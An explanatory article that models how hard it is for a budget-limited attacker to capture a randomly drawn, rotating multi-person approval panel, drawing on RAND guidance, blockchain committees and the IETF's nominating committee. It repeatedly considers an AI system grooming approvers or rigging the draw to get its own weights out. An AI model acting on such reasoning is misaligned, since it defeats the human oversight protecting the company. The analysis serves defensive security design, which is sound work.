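# How Hard Is It to Capture a Randomly Drawn, Rotating Panel of Approvers? Models of an Attacker with a Limited Budget

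## What do these models describe, and what do their symbols mean?

Multi-person approval is a security arrangement in which a sensitive action goes ahead only when several people consent. The simplest version requires two people, and security standards call it dual authorization or two-person control. An attacker who wins over only one employee still can't get the action approved. How much protection the arrangement gives depends partly on how many people the attacker must win over, how likely that is, and whether it helps to choose the approvers by lot and replace them often. Probability theory gives fairly simple answers to these questions if we first specify exactly what the attacker can do.

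An AI company, for example, might want to protect the weights of its best model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Copying them requires authorisation from any three of five approvers. The attacker could be an intelligence service, a criminal group or an AI system trying to get its own weights out of the company. Winning over a vetted employee takes time, and this attacker can make ten serious attempts a year. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries once with each of the five approvers has about a 16% chance of winning over at least three, and uses only half the year's budget.

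AI companies already use smaller versions of this. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights requires two-party authorization. Its page on frontier model security describes the general pattern, in which nobody has standing access to critical systems and an engineer must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. RAND recommended stricter controls in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. At the third of the report's five security levels, meant to stop crime syndicates and disloyal insiders, every authorised copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people can make copies.

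*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against attacks by the most capable states, requires dual authorization for operations on model weights. It also reproduces advice from NIST, the US standards agency, that organisations consider rotating this duty to reduce collusion. The advice includes no estimate of how much rotation helps or how often to rotate.

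### Approvers, panels and capture

An approver is a person whose consent counts towards allowing a protected action. The pool is everyone who may be drawn as an approver, and the panel is the group serving at one time or on one request. The threshold is the number of panel members who must approve. In the running example, the company draws a panel of five from a pool of 100 and needs three approvals. A pool of 100 is generous. RAND's limit of 20 applies to people who may copy weights, not to those who may approve copying, but it suggests that a company would trust few people to give that approval.

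An approver is captured if they will approve what the attacker wants, whether the attacker persuaded, bribed, deceived or coerced them. Captured approvers need not be disloyal. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target. For example, the recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the scheme will slow it down.

Panel capture means that at least k of the n panel members are captured. This definition assumes that every other member refuses. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) distinguishes controlling a majority of a sampled committee from swinging an unclear decision. Honest members sometimes vote the wrong way unprompted, so an attacker may need fewer than k captured members. If each uncaptured approver had a 5% chance of approving a harmful request, the 16% in the opening example would rise to 21%.

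An attacker may also want to block an action, such as shutting down a model, which requires n − k + 1 members to withhold consent. On a three-of-five panel, that is again three people. *Dynamic Probabilistic Reliable Broadcast* (Anikina, Bezerra and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol that must guard against both kinds of attack. Small, changing groups of computers witness messages sent across a network, and each group must contain at least k working witnesses and at most k − 1 faulty ones. The models of panel capture deal with an attacker who wants the panel to approve an action.

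| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | People in the pool | 100 |
| n | Members of the panel | 5 |
| k | Approvals needed (threshold) | 3 |
| B | People the attacker can try to win over in the period | 10 a year |
| p | Chance that one attempt captures the person approached (success rate) | 0.3 |
| m | Captured people in the pool at the time of the draw | B × p = 3 on average, if all ten attempts come first |
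| T | Time an approver serves before being replaced (term) | varies |
| G | Time from first contact until a person is captured (grooming time) | varies |
| r | Chance that a person approached reports it (report rate) | 0 to begin with |

The 0.3 is an illustrative value, not a measured persuasion rate. B counts people, and each person gets one attempt. This limit can greatly affect the result. If the attacker in the opening example made two attempts on each of the same five approvers, and the second were as likely to succeed as the first, each approver's chance of capture would rise to 51% and the chance of panel capture to 52%. Someone who has already refused is probably harder to persuade, so the actual chance of panel capture should be between the chance with one attempt per approver and 52%.

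### What a budget consists of

The question only makes sense if the attacker's resources are limited. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) notes that an adversary with unlimited funds for bribes can break any system whose participants respond to incentives, so it gives its adversary a fixed sum to divide among them at will. Limits can also cover resources other than money. RAND combines funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation into a single scale.

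Money barely limits the best-funded attackers. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Even at $10 million per approver, an invented and high figure, that budget pays for a hundred attempts, enough to cover the entire pool in the running example. The cheapest attempts cost almost nothing. RAND cites a phishing service at $400 a month that supports tens of thousands of emails a month, and reports that language models are already automating spearphishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to the victim. These cheap attempts presumably have a much lower success rate than a friendship cultivated over half a year. B and p therefore have to come from the same kind of attempt, because no attacker can send ten thousand emails that each succeed as often as a patient recruiter does.

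The attacker's remaining resource is the exposure it can risk. Every approach to a loyal employee risks a report to the security team, which can end the operation. RAND thinks outsiders overrate this risk, because a recruiter using a false identity reveals little when a target reports the contact.

An AI attacker could have an enormous budget in conversations but a tiny one in exposure. A model can hold thousands of conversations at once, at little cost and without tiring. But if it works inside the company that built it, the company may log what it writes, and one credible report could lead the company to shut down or retrain every copy, whereas a human spy ring can sometimes carry on after losing a member. An AI that has got hold of outside accounts and can pose as a stranger is in a better position, closer to that of RAND's recruiter. This is reasoning, not a finding, but because B is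 whichever limit the attacker reaches first, it explains how a budget of ten could be realistic for an attacker capable of ten thousand conversations.

### Two formulas

The first calculation concerns a panel whose members the attacker approaches directly. Each of n people falls with probability p, independently of the others. The number captured then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of at least k captures is

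P(at least k) = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. For the three-of-five panel with p = 0.3, there are ten ways to choose which three are captured, and each has probability 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.01323, so the probability of exactly three captures is 13.2%. Exactly four captures adds 2.8% and all five adds 0.2%, for a total of 16.3%.

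Designers of blockchains, shared ledgers maintained by many computers, use the same sum to size their committees. In *Fait Accompli Committee Selection*, Gaži, Kiayias and Russell give the example of a 30-seat committee drawn from a population in which the adversary controls one third of the stake (the holdings that carry voting weight). The adversary gets at least half the seats about 4% of the time. The binomial applies because the standard method draws each seat separately, so one party can hold several.

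A panel of people is different, since nobody sits on it twice. Suppose m members of the pool are already captured when the company draws n names. The number of captured people on the panel follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(at least k) = sum, for i from k to n, of C(m, i) × C(N − m, n − i) / C(N, n)

The top of the fraction counts the panels with exactly i captured members, and the bottom counts all possible panels. (Terms that ask for more captured or uncaptured people than the pool contains are zero.)

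For example, a pool of ten people contains four who are captured, and a panel of three needs two approvals. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible panels. Of these, C(4, 2) × C(6, 1) = 6 × 6 = 36 have exactly two captured members, and C(4, 3) = 4 have three. So 40 of the 120 panels are captured, or one in three.

The binomial with p = 0.4 would have given 35.2%. The gap arises because each draw changes the mix of people left in the pool. OpenStax's *4.5 Hypergeometric Distribution*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a softball team picked from 11 men and 13 women: the chance that the second pick is a man is 11/23 after a woman and 10/23 after a man. Similarly, once one captured person is on the panel of three, only three of the nine people left are captured. The gap shrinks as the pool grows. With 30 captured people in a pool of 100, the chance of panel capture in the running example is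 15.8%, close to the binomial's 16.3%.

When the pool is large, the binomial and hypergeometric formulas give similar results for the same numbers, but they take different inputs. The binomial takes the attacker's success rate against the people they target, while the hypergeometric takes the share of the whole pool they have captured. Ten attempts a year can capture at most 10% of a pool of 100 annually.

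### When the attacker chooses targets

The right calculation depends on whether the attacker knows who will serve, and on how long capture takes once they know. Cryptographers and designers of distributed systems have used these distinctions for decades, and their terms work well for panels of approvers.

A static adversary must choose targets before the draw. *zk-DEAP* (2026), a protocol for combining encrypted data from many participants, assumes such an adversary, who corrupts a fixed set of participants before the protocol begins and keeps the same set throughout. Against human approvers, this attacker spreads ten efforts over the pool and hopes that the draw selects the people captured, so the hypergeometric formula applies. The draw has to be unpredictable. Gaži and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the selection procedure in full, and they warn of "precognition attacks" on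 any procedure without randomness. A rota published a year ahead would have the same weakness, because an attacker would know the panel's names before choosing targets.

A delayed adaptive adversary sees who serves and then picks targets, but needs time to capture them. *Solida* (2016), which presents a blockchain design, uses the name and credits the formal version to Pass and Shi. It assumes that even an adversary who starts capturing a committee member as soon as that member emerges will finish only after the member has left. Anikina and colleagues call their version a "slow adaptive adversary". In it, corruption takes effect only after the other working computers have completed a set number of rounds, which can amount to hours or days.

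*Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021), a survey of blockchains that split their work among several committees, gives the delay a symbol and requires it to exceed two periods of service. In the designs it considers, members are visible for one period before they serve. It adds that existing designs do not discuss how long corruption actually takes. For human approvers, the corresponding delay is the grooming time G, which should be compared with the term T plus any time the attacker knows the approver's name before the term starts. If G is longer than that total, the approver leaves before being captured. If G is much shorter, the attacker can work on all five members in turn or together, and the chance of capturing the panel is again the binomial's 16.3%, despite the lottery.

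The worst case for the defender is an attacker who captures instantly. In *Multi-party Quantum Computation*, a thesis on joint computation among parties who distrust one another, the participants elect a small group to decide something, and the adversary waits to see who is elected and then corrupts them. *Albatross* (2019), another blockchain design, acknowledges that a strictly adaptive adversary corrupts instantly but considers it more realistic that corruption takes some time. Its own defence relies on an attacker having only seconds. People can rarely be captured that quickly, though a convincing forged instruction, or blackmail material gathered in advance, might come close. Fast rotation does not help against instant capture, but secrecy does. Solida notes that Algorand, a blockchain, can tolerate instant corruption because it hides its committee members' identities.

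In these computing models, the adversary usually succeeds with every corruption it attempts, up to a fixed limit, so an instant attacker with a budget of three would capture a three-of-five panel. Against people, the probability p that an attempt succeeds is below 1, so the same attacker may fail even with unlimited time.

### Four assumptions

The formulas rest on four simplifications, which the following sections drop one by one. Some make the defence look better than it is and others make it look worse, so their errors can partly cancel.

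Independence means that capturing one approver doesn't change the odds of capturing the others. This assumption overstates the panel's security, since a single forged document might fool every approver.

Equal susceptibility gives every approver the same p, and the direction of the resulting error depends on how freely the attacker can choose targets. Suppose three of five fixed approvers can each be captured with probability 0.5 and the other two never can. The average is still 0.3, but capturing the panel now requires capturing all three persuadable members, which happens only 12.5% of the time. Differences in susceptibility instead help an attacker who can choose from a large pool and tell who is persuadable, because the attacker can avoid the approvers who are hard to persuade.

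Permanent capture means that an approver, once won over, never switches back. This assumption is standard for static adversaries, as in zk-DEAP. It favours the attacker, because in reality people have second thoughts and bribes may need renewing. Cryptographers also study "mobile" adversaries, whose set of corrupted parties changes over time.

The last assumption is that nobody reports an approach, so r = 0. This heavily favours the attacker, because seven of every ten attempts in the running example fail, and each failure leaves someone who knows about the attempt and could report it.

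## How much does drawing approvers at random from a pool protect them?

Drawing approvers at random makes an attacker waste effort. An attacker who knows which five people will serve can aim every attempt at someone whose vote counts, but one who must make ten attempts before the five are drawn from a pool of 100 will approach an average of only 0.5 future panel members. This protection can be very large, but it disappears if the attacker can reach the whole pool or learns the names in time to act on them.

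### Ten attempts, before and after the names are known

In the running example, an attacker who tries once with each member of a known panel has a 16.3% chance of capturing it. If the attacker must instead act before the draw and makes all ten attempts, each on a different member of the pool, the panel is captured only if the draw includes at least three people who gave in. There are C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 possible panels. Of these, C(10, 3) × C(90, 2) = 120 × 4,005 = 480,600, or 0.64%, contain exactly three of the ten people approached. All three must also have given in, which has probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. The same steps work for panels with four or five of the ten.

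| Approached people on the panel | Chance of such a draw | Chance that at least three of them are captured | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.638% | 2.7% | 0.0172% |
| 4 | 0.025% | 8.4% | 0.0021% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 16.3% | 0.0001% |
| Total | | | 0.019% |

The attacker's chance of success is about one in 5,200, roughly 840 times lower than against the known panel. The average number of captured panel members falls only tenfold, from 1.5 to 0.15. The chance of success falls much further because the attacker needs three captured members on the same panel. If each is ten times less likely, all three together are nearly a thousand times less likely.

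The calculation has to account for variation in the number of people captured, because most of the risk comes from lucky runs in which the attacker captures four, five or six. Ten attempts with a 30% chance of success each capture three people on average, but putting m = 3 into the hypergeometric formula gives 0.006%, about a third of the right answer.

An attacker who approaches ten people in a pool of 100 and captures all of them has a 0.66% chance of controlling the panel. This is the upper limit for ten attempts, whatever the success rate p. In a pool of 20, the limit is 50%. These limits are useful because p is very hard to estimate, whereas a security team can at least debate how many people an attacker could approach.

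### Why a larger pool helps so much

If an attacker has captured m of the N people in the pool, the chance that three particular panel members are all captured is m/N × (m − 1)/(N − 1) × (m − 2)/(N − 2). A panel of five contains ten groups of three, so the risk that at least three members are captured is at most ten times this product, and close to that when m is small. In general, if the attacker needs k members, the risk scales roughly as (m/N)ᵏ. With a threshold of three and the same m, doubling the pool should cut the risk by a factor of about eight.

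| Captured people in the pool (m) | Pool of 100 | Pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.006% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 0.66% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 0.76% |
| 30 | 15.8% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 10.1% |

The table gives exact values for a single draw; repeated draws give the attacker more chances. Doubling the pool cuts the risk by a factor of 7.7 at m = 10, but only by a factor of five at m = 50, because the approximation no longer holds once the attacker controls a large part of the pool. The risk in the last row is 50% by symmetry, since a panel of five drawn from a half-captured pool is as likely to have a captured majority as an honest one.

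By the same law, small pools give less protection. If the attacker makes ten attempts at p = 0.3, the risk is 0.15% for a pool of 50 and 2.3% for a pool of 20, which is the number of people RAND would allow to copy weights. For a pool of ten, the risk is the full 16.3%, because the attacker can approach everyone.

N must also count only the people who might actually serve. Mariani, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain Scalability and Security*, require every potential committee member to have the same chance of selection, because an attacker would otherwise concentrate on those most likely to be chosen. If a company lists 100 approvers but half of them are always travelling or on other shifts, an attacker who knows this has only 50 people to target, and the risk is eight times higher than the list suggests. The gap can be much larger. Algorand, a blockchain that picks its committees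 by lot, had more than 1.7 million active accounts in May 2022, but Liao, Golab and Zahedi (2023), in *IRS*, report that only 361 had recently taken part in running it.

### When the attacker's reach grows with the pool

All of this assumes that the attacker can approach a fixed number of people, however large the pool is. Mariani and colleagues also assume that m doesn't depend on N, because their attacker has a limited budget and must spend some of it on each fake participant.

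Other models of the same kind of system assume the opposite. Liao and colleagues give every participant the same fixed probability of corruption, below one third. Gaži and colleagues let the adversary control a fixed share of the stake. Under either assumption, adding participants in the same proportions also adds corrupted ones, so a larger pool no longer reduces the risk. If one tenth of the pool is captured, the risk to a three-of-five panel is 0.48% for a pool of 50, 0.66% for 100 and 0.76% for 200. The risk rises slightly with pool size, towards a limit of 0.86%, because drawing a captured person from a small pool leaves noticeably fewer captured people for the remaining draws.

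If the attacker approaches all 100 people once, the draw gives no protection at all. The lottery takes no account of who has given in, so each of the five people it picks is captured with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The risk is exactly the known panel's 16.3%. (The 15.8% in the table is for exactly 30 captured people; here the number varies around 30.)

The protection depends on whether an attacker can reach a fixed number of people or a fixed share of the pool. A recruiter who spends months befriending each target can reach roughly a fixed number. A language model that can write a tailored message to every employee can reach roughly a fixed share, though its messages probably succeed much less often. Against a randomly drawn panel, a method that reaches all 100 people in the pool and works on just 2.7% of them matches ten careful attempts that each have a 30% chance of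 success, because both capture about three people. Against a known panel of five, the mass method would succeed only 0.02% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the careful one. Random drawing therefore removes most of the advantage of patient recruitment and makes mass persuasion relatively more attractive, although messaging everyone also gives more people a chance to report the attack.

### Weaker recruits

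A company can rarely double its pool without lowering its standards. The new people may be less experienced, less thoroughly vetted or less attached to the company, any of which could make them easier to win over.

For an attacker with ten attempts, the risk depends roughly on (B × p/N)³, so doubling the pool offsets a doubling of p. If the attacker can't tell old members from new ones and picks targets at random, the larger pool is worse only if the average success rate rises from 0.3 to above about 0.6. With 100 original members at 0.3, the 100 recruits would have to be at about 0.9, which seems implausibly high.

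An attacker who can spot the recruits will ignore everyone else, so the break-even success rate with the recruits is then 0.6. More generally, if the pool grows by a factor c, the expansion breaks even when the recruits are c + 1 times as persuadable as the original members if the attacker chooses blindly, but only c times as persuadable if the attacker can pick them out. In the second case, even a slight drop in standards cancels the benefit of a small expansion. Adding ten people to a pool of 100, for example, makes things worse if the attacker's success rate with them is above about 0.33.

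Adding even slightly weaker approvers helps an attacker who can reach everyone. Suppose an attempt on any of the 100 new people has a 0.5 chance of success. An attacker with ten attempts who targets only the new people has a 0.011% chance of capturing the panel, down from 0.019%. An attacker who approaches the entire enlarged pool has about a 32% chance, up from 16.3%. The increase is far larger than the decrease in absolute terms, so a company should accept noticeably weaker approvers only if it's confident that nobody can reach the whole pool with a method that works.

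### Planted members and the IETF's nominating committee

An attacker can also skip persuasion and put its own people into the pool. A planted member has an effective success rate of 1. Adding ten of them to 100 genuine members gives the attacker a 0.50% chance of capturing the panel, 26 times the chance from ten ordinary attempts at persuasion. With 100 planted members, the attacker controls half the pool and has a 50% chance. Blockchains are especially exposed to this because anyone can open an account. Algorand weights its lottery by the money each account holds, so splitting a balance among many accounts does not improve the odds of being drawn, as Liao and colleagues explain.

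The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, faces this problem with a panel of people, because it fills its leadership posts through a nominating committee drawn by lot from volunteers. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, gives ten volunteers a vote. Each volunteer must have an equal chance of selection, and no more than two of the ten may have the same primary affiliation, usually an employer. At least seven must take part in a vote on candidates, and other bodies then confirm or reject the committee's choices.

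*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) updates the rules on who may volunteer. A person qualifies by attending three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online, by serving as chair or secretary of a working group in the past three years, or by being a listed author or editor of at least two IETF documents in the past five years. Counting online attendance made it much cheaper for an attacker to plant volunteers in the pool. The attacker previously had to send each volunteer on three trips of about five days over at least eight months, but now the volunteer can log in to three meetings over the same period at no financial cost. One person could also register under several names and serve under whichever one the lottery picks.

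Duke uses the hypergeometric formula to estimate how many planted volunteers an attacker would need. If we ignore the employer limit, an attacker facing 300 genuine volunteers needs 365 of its own, or 55% of the enlarged pool, for a better than even chance of winning six of the ten seats. The IETF had 168 volunteers in 2026, and by the same calculation an attacker would need about 200. It would be hard to add that many strangers unnoticed, and Duke treats a sudden surge of unknown volunteers as an early warning. The eight-month wait gives the IETF's leaders time to investigate or change the rules. Easier eligibility makes the attack easier, but it also brings in more genuine volunteers, which partly offsets the attacker's advantage.

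The limit of two seats per employer makes the attack even harder. A single organisation can no longer win six seats under its own name, so at least three must conspire, or the attacker must lie about affiliations. Duke estimates that three conspiring organisations would need 771 volunteers between them for an even chance. This may be too high, because the formula in Duke's appendix treats every committee that satisfies the limit as equally likely. The real lottery goes down a shuffled list and skips people whose employer already has two seats, so an organisation that floods the list almost always gets its two. Under the real procedure, roughly 570 volunteers would be enough for an even chance, which is still about 200 more than without the limit.

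The limit matters even when nobody is attacking. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people, about 30 of whom gave Huawei as their affiliation. Without a limit, there would have been a 19% chance of at least three Huawei employees on the committee. *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows that four of the first ten names drawn the next year were from Huawei. The chair had to pass over three Huawei employees and go to the thirteenth name to fill ten seats. Nothing suggests that these volunteers were coordinating; a large employer sends many people. In a message to an IETF mailing list, *Re: Final Announcement of Qualified Volunteers* (2013), a participant recalled that the limit was introduced after a committee had three members from one employer. The participant said that people thought this "smelled bad", though there was no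 particular evidence of misconduct.

A company could similarly limit how many approvers come from one team. A random draw will sometimes select several people who report to the same manager, and they are easier to influence together than people from different departments. Vetting is the company's stronger defence against planted members, because a company decides whom to hire, whereas the IETF accepts anyone who qualifies.

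### A lottery that nobody can steer

The calculations also assume that the attacker can't influence the draw. Suppose ten of the 100 people in the pool are captured, and the lottery's administrator works for the attacker. A single honest draw produces a captured panel 0.66% of the time. If the administrator secretly runs the draw 100 times and announces the result that best suits the attacker, the chance rises to 49%. An AI system with control over the scheduling software could do the same in a fraction of a second.

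*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a method that prevents this. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the exact selection algorithm and the future events that will supply the randomness, such as named public lotteries. Once the results are out, the administrator joins the numbers into one string and runs it through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The administrator divides that number by the number of people on the list, and the remainder determines who is picked first. To pick the next person, the administrator changes a counter attached to the string and repeats the calculation. Anyone can check the result by doing the same calculation.

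Eastlake recommends that the last lottery to report should supply a large part of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with slight influence over that lottery could work out in advance which result gives the best panel for them. The list also has to stay fixed, because adding or deleting one name changes the number used in the division and can change every selection. Someone who edits the list after seeing the lottery numbers can effectively choose among panels. To avoid this, Eastlake recommends leaving ineligible people on the list and skipping them if the lottery picks them.

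The IETF changed its lottery schedule for this reason in 2025. Under the original schedule, some lottery results would have come out while people could still contest the list of volunteers. After complaints, the chair announced in *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) that every lottery would take place after the contest period ended.

### Keeping the names secret until the decision

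Eastlake's method makes the panel public, since anyone who can check the draw can also see the names. The IETF wants this so that its members can challenge the result, but it also gives an attacker a list of targets. The IETF announced all ten voting members of the current committee in mid-July 2026, and the timetable on its page *NomCom 2026* (2026) has deliberations beginning on 7 November, so an attacker had 16 weeks to work on known people. An attacker could even gain influence within the rules by hiring a member during that time, because a member who changes employer after the draw keeps the seat, even if the new employer then has more than two members on the committee.

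In the running example, publishing the names early enough brings the risk back up to 16.3%. If the names are kept secret, the risk stays at 0.019% even if the attacker makes all ten attempts after the draw, because ten people chosen blindly are as likely to include three panel members after the draw as before it.

A partial leak also weakens the protection. Suppose the attacker learns some of the five names, approaches each of those people once, and uses the rest of the ten attempts on others in the pool without knowing who is on the panel.

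| Panel names the attacker knows | Chance of panel capture |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 0.71% |
| 3 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 16.3% |

Each of the first two leaked names multiplies the risk by about six. Leaking one name raises the risk about as much as cutting the pool from 100 to somewhat over 50.

The simplest way to keep the names secret is to have one system make the draw and notify each approver privately, but whoever controls that system then knows the whole panel. Algorand avoids this with cryptographic sortition, in which each participant runs their own part of the lottery. As Liao and colleagues describe it, everyone starts from the same public random number. Each participant signs it with a private key, hashes the signature and reads the result as a number between 0 and 1. Anyone whose number falls below a threshold is on the committee. Nobody can compute the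 number without the private key, and the participant can later use the signature to prove that they won the seat fairly. Gaži and colleagues note that this protects against an adversary who chooses targets after seeing the public random number.

The threshold fixes only the average number of members, which is a problem for small panels. A company with 100 approvers could set it at 0.05 to get five members on average, but about 12% of draws would produce fewer than three, too few to approve anything. The company would need to raise the threshold, which produces larger panels, or repeat failed draws. This variation matters less for Algorand because its committees are larger.

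Sortition also stops hiding members once they vote, because the proof of selection carries their signature. In *Secret Quorums*, Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi consider an adversary fast enough to exploit this. It sees the first vote, instantly corrupts the voter and erases the vote before enough other computers receive it. By repeating this, it can stop the committee from ever reaching a decision.

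Their solution uses ring signatures, which prove that someone on a given list signed a message without revealing who. The proof shows that enough legitimate committee members approved, but hides their names even afterwards. The attacker can then do no better than corrupt people at random. In the running example, any given honest person in the pool would have only about a 5% chance of being on the panel, as far as the attacker could tell.

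An attacker can't capture human approvers in the milliseconds between sending a vote and its arrival, so a company that draws a new panel for every request could do without ring signatures and reveal the names once the decision is final. Investigators could then question the people who approved a harmful action, which permanent anonymity would prevent. But if the same panel handles many requests, the first signed approval exposes its members for the rest of their term, so the company must either hide who approved what or replace the panel before an attacker can use the names.

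Cryptography hides only the signatures. Perion and colleagues assume that the adversary can see who sends messages to whom, so they mix many decisions together to hide who took part in which. An office produces similar clues, such as calendar entries, access logs and a sudden meeting with the security team. An outside recruiter would see few of them, but an AI system that manages the company's email and calendars might see nearly all.

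## How short must a term be compared with the time needed to win someone over?

A company that keeps the same panel for many requests gives an attacker time to win over its members. In the simplest model, the attacker learns the names on the first day, starts work on all five approvers at once and has until the end of the term T. Whether that is long enough depends on the grooming time G and on how much G varies from person to person.

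### Fixed and random grooming times

Suppose grooming always takes exactly six months. If approvers serve for five months, they all leave before the attacker finishes, and the risk is zero. If they serve for seven months, the attacker has a month to use everyone it has captured. In this model, any term shorter than the grooming time G is completely safe, so there is no reason to make it much shorter.

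Now suppose instead that an approver who hasn't yet given in has the same small chance of doing so every day. The grooming time then follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is G, the chance that the attacker captures a given approver by the end of the term is

1 − e^(−T/G)

No term is completely safe, because the chance of capturing an approver is always above zero. With a term of G/4, or about six weeks if G is six months, the chance is 22.1% per approver. Substituting this for p in the binomial formula gives a 7.5% chance that at least three of the five are captured. With a term equal to G, the chance is 63.2% per approver and 74% for the panel.

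These figures assume that everyone gives in eventually. In the running example only 30% of approvers ever do, so we multiply each approver's chance by 0.3. This makes the risk to the panel 0.26% for a term of G/4 and 5.0% for a term of G, and the risk approaches the earlier 16.3% as the term gets longer. The calculations below keep the harsher assumption that everyone gives in, to isolate the effect of timing, except where another success rate is stated.

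The figures are also for the last day of the term, when the attacker has had the most time. An attacker who can choose when to submit the harmful request will wait until then. If the request comes at a random moment instead, the risk falls from 74% to 32% for a term of G, and from 7.5% to 2.2% for a term of G/4.

An attacker gains a great deal by working on all five approvers at once, because it needs only the three who give in first. In the exponential model, the third capture then comes after 0.78G on average, and the attacker has a 74% chance of capturing three people within a term of G. A recruiter who can groom only one person at a time needs 3G on average and has an 8.0% chance of capturing three within the same term. A term short enough to stop a lone human recruiter may therefore be far too long to stop an AI system that can keep up many relationships at once.

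### Grooming in stages

In the exponential model, someone the attacker has spent five months befriending is no closer to giving in than someone it met yesterday. This is reasonable for a phishing campaign, in which each new message has about the same small chance of fooling the target. The model describes slow recruitment poorly, because the attacker might have to make contact, build trust and obtain a small favour before asking for anything serious.

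An Erlang distribution describes this better. It splits grooming into s stages that follow one another, each with an exponentially distributed length and a mean of G/s. The chance that the attacker completes all s stages within the term is

1 − e^(−sT/G) × sum, for j from 0 to s − 1, of (sT/G)ʲ / j!

For three stages and a term of G/4, sT/G is 0.75. The sum is 1 + 0.75 + 0.28 = 2.03, and multiplying it by e^(−0.75) gives 0.959. Each approver therefore has a 4.1% chance of being captured, compared with 22.1% if grooming has a single stage of the same average length. The difference is larger for the panel because the attacker must capture three people.

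| Stages of grooming | Panel capture, T = G/4 | Panel capture, T = G/2 | Panel capture, T = G | Longest term with a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 7.5% | 31% | 74% | about 0.11 G |
| 3 | 0.06% | 5.1% | 64% | about 0.38 G |
| 5 | 0.0007% | 1.1% | 61% | about 0.50 G |

As the number of stages grows, the grooming time varies less and the model approaches the one with a fixed G. Patient recruitment should usually lie between the two extremes, since it requires several steps but doesn't take equally long with everyone.

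If grooming takes six months on average, a company that wants to keep the risk below 1% needs terms of about 20 days in the one-stage (exponential) model, 10 weeks with three stages and 13 weeks with five. The company therefore can't choose a term length from the average grooming time alone, though in all three models a term close to that average carries a risk above 60%. Terms can be longer if fewer approvers can ever be won over. With the running example's rate of 30%, even the one-stage model allows terms of about 11 weeks.

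### Why the fastest successes matter most

The Erlang model still treats everyone alike, but a recruiter might quickly win over someone who is deep in debt or furious with the company, and need years to win over a contented colleague.

Suppose an attacker can win over one approver in five within a month, and needs seven and a quarter months for each of the others. The average is still six months. With a three-month term, the attacker captures every approver in the easily persuaded fifth and none of the others, so each seat has a 20% chance of being captured and the panel has a 5.8% chance. Cutting the term to six weeks doesn't change these odds. Extra training that makes the other approvers slower to win over doesn't change them either, although it raises the average grooming time. To lower the odds, the company has to make the term shorter than a month or keep the easily persuaded fifth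 out of the pool.

A mixture of easy and difficult targets can make the risk even higher than in the exponential model. With a term just over a month long, the risk is still 5.8%, compared with about 2.8% in the exponential model with the same six-month average. Grooming in stages puts the risk between the two extremes, but a mixture of targets can push it outside them.

For a company, the useful number is the share of approvers an attacker could win over within one term. This is also easier to test than the average time needed to win someone over. A red team, people hired to imitate an attacker, could work on volunteers for one term and count how many give in, without waiting a year to see how long the most stubborn ones hold out. But a small test could miss a rare weakness. If 5% of the pool would give in within a term, a test on 20 people would find none of them about 36% of the time.

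### The notice period

So far we have assumed that the attacker learns the names on the first day of the term. Companies often announce appointments earlier, to arrange training or clear people's calendars. The attacker then has from the day it can learn an approver's name until that approver's last day of service to win them over.

Even short notice of an appointment can make panel capture much more likely. With a three-month term and an average grooming time of six months, one month's notice raises the risk from 5.1% to about 20% if grooming has three stages, and from 31% to 47% in the exponential model. A company could avoid most of this increase by training everyone in the pool in advance and telling approvers about their appointment only when they start.

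The notice period also explains why the survey *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* requires corruption to take longer than two epochs, or periods of service. Computers compete to serve in the next epoch by solving a computational puzzle during the current one, and they reveal their identities when they submit their solutions. A computer that finds a solution at the start of one epoch is therefore visible for almost all of that epoch and all of the next.

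The factor of two is specific to this selection method. If a company gives two weeks' notice of a 13-week term, the window is 15 weeks, or about 1.15 terms. If it publishes a rota a year ahead, the window is more than a year, and shortening the terms hardly reduces it.

An attacker can also start grooming people in the pool before the draw. Someone it has groomed for five months by then may need only one more month, however short the term is. The size of the pool protects against this attacker, because the 0.66% limit for ten attempts on a pool of 100 holds whatever the length of the term. Short terms work only alongside a random draw that the attacker can't predict.

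### How distributed computing states the assumption

Pass and Shi define the delay precisely in *Hybrid Consensus* (2017). The adversary issues an order to corrupt a particular computer, and the order takes effect τ rounds later, where a round is one step of the protocol. Until then the computer remains honest. Setting τ to zero gives the instant adversary, and setting it to infinity gives the static one.

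They also account for an attacker who starts early. To stay within its budget, the adversary must leave more than a set share of the computers untargeted, and a computer counts as targeted as soon as the adversary orders its corruption, even while it is still honest. A company could likewise count any approver contacted by a suspicious stranger as captured, at least when it works out how many captured approvers the panel can tolerate.

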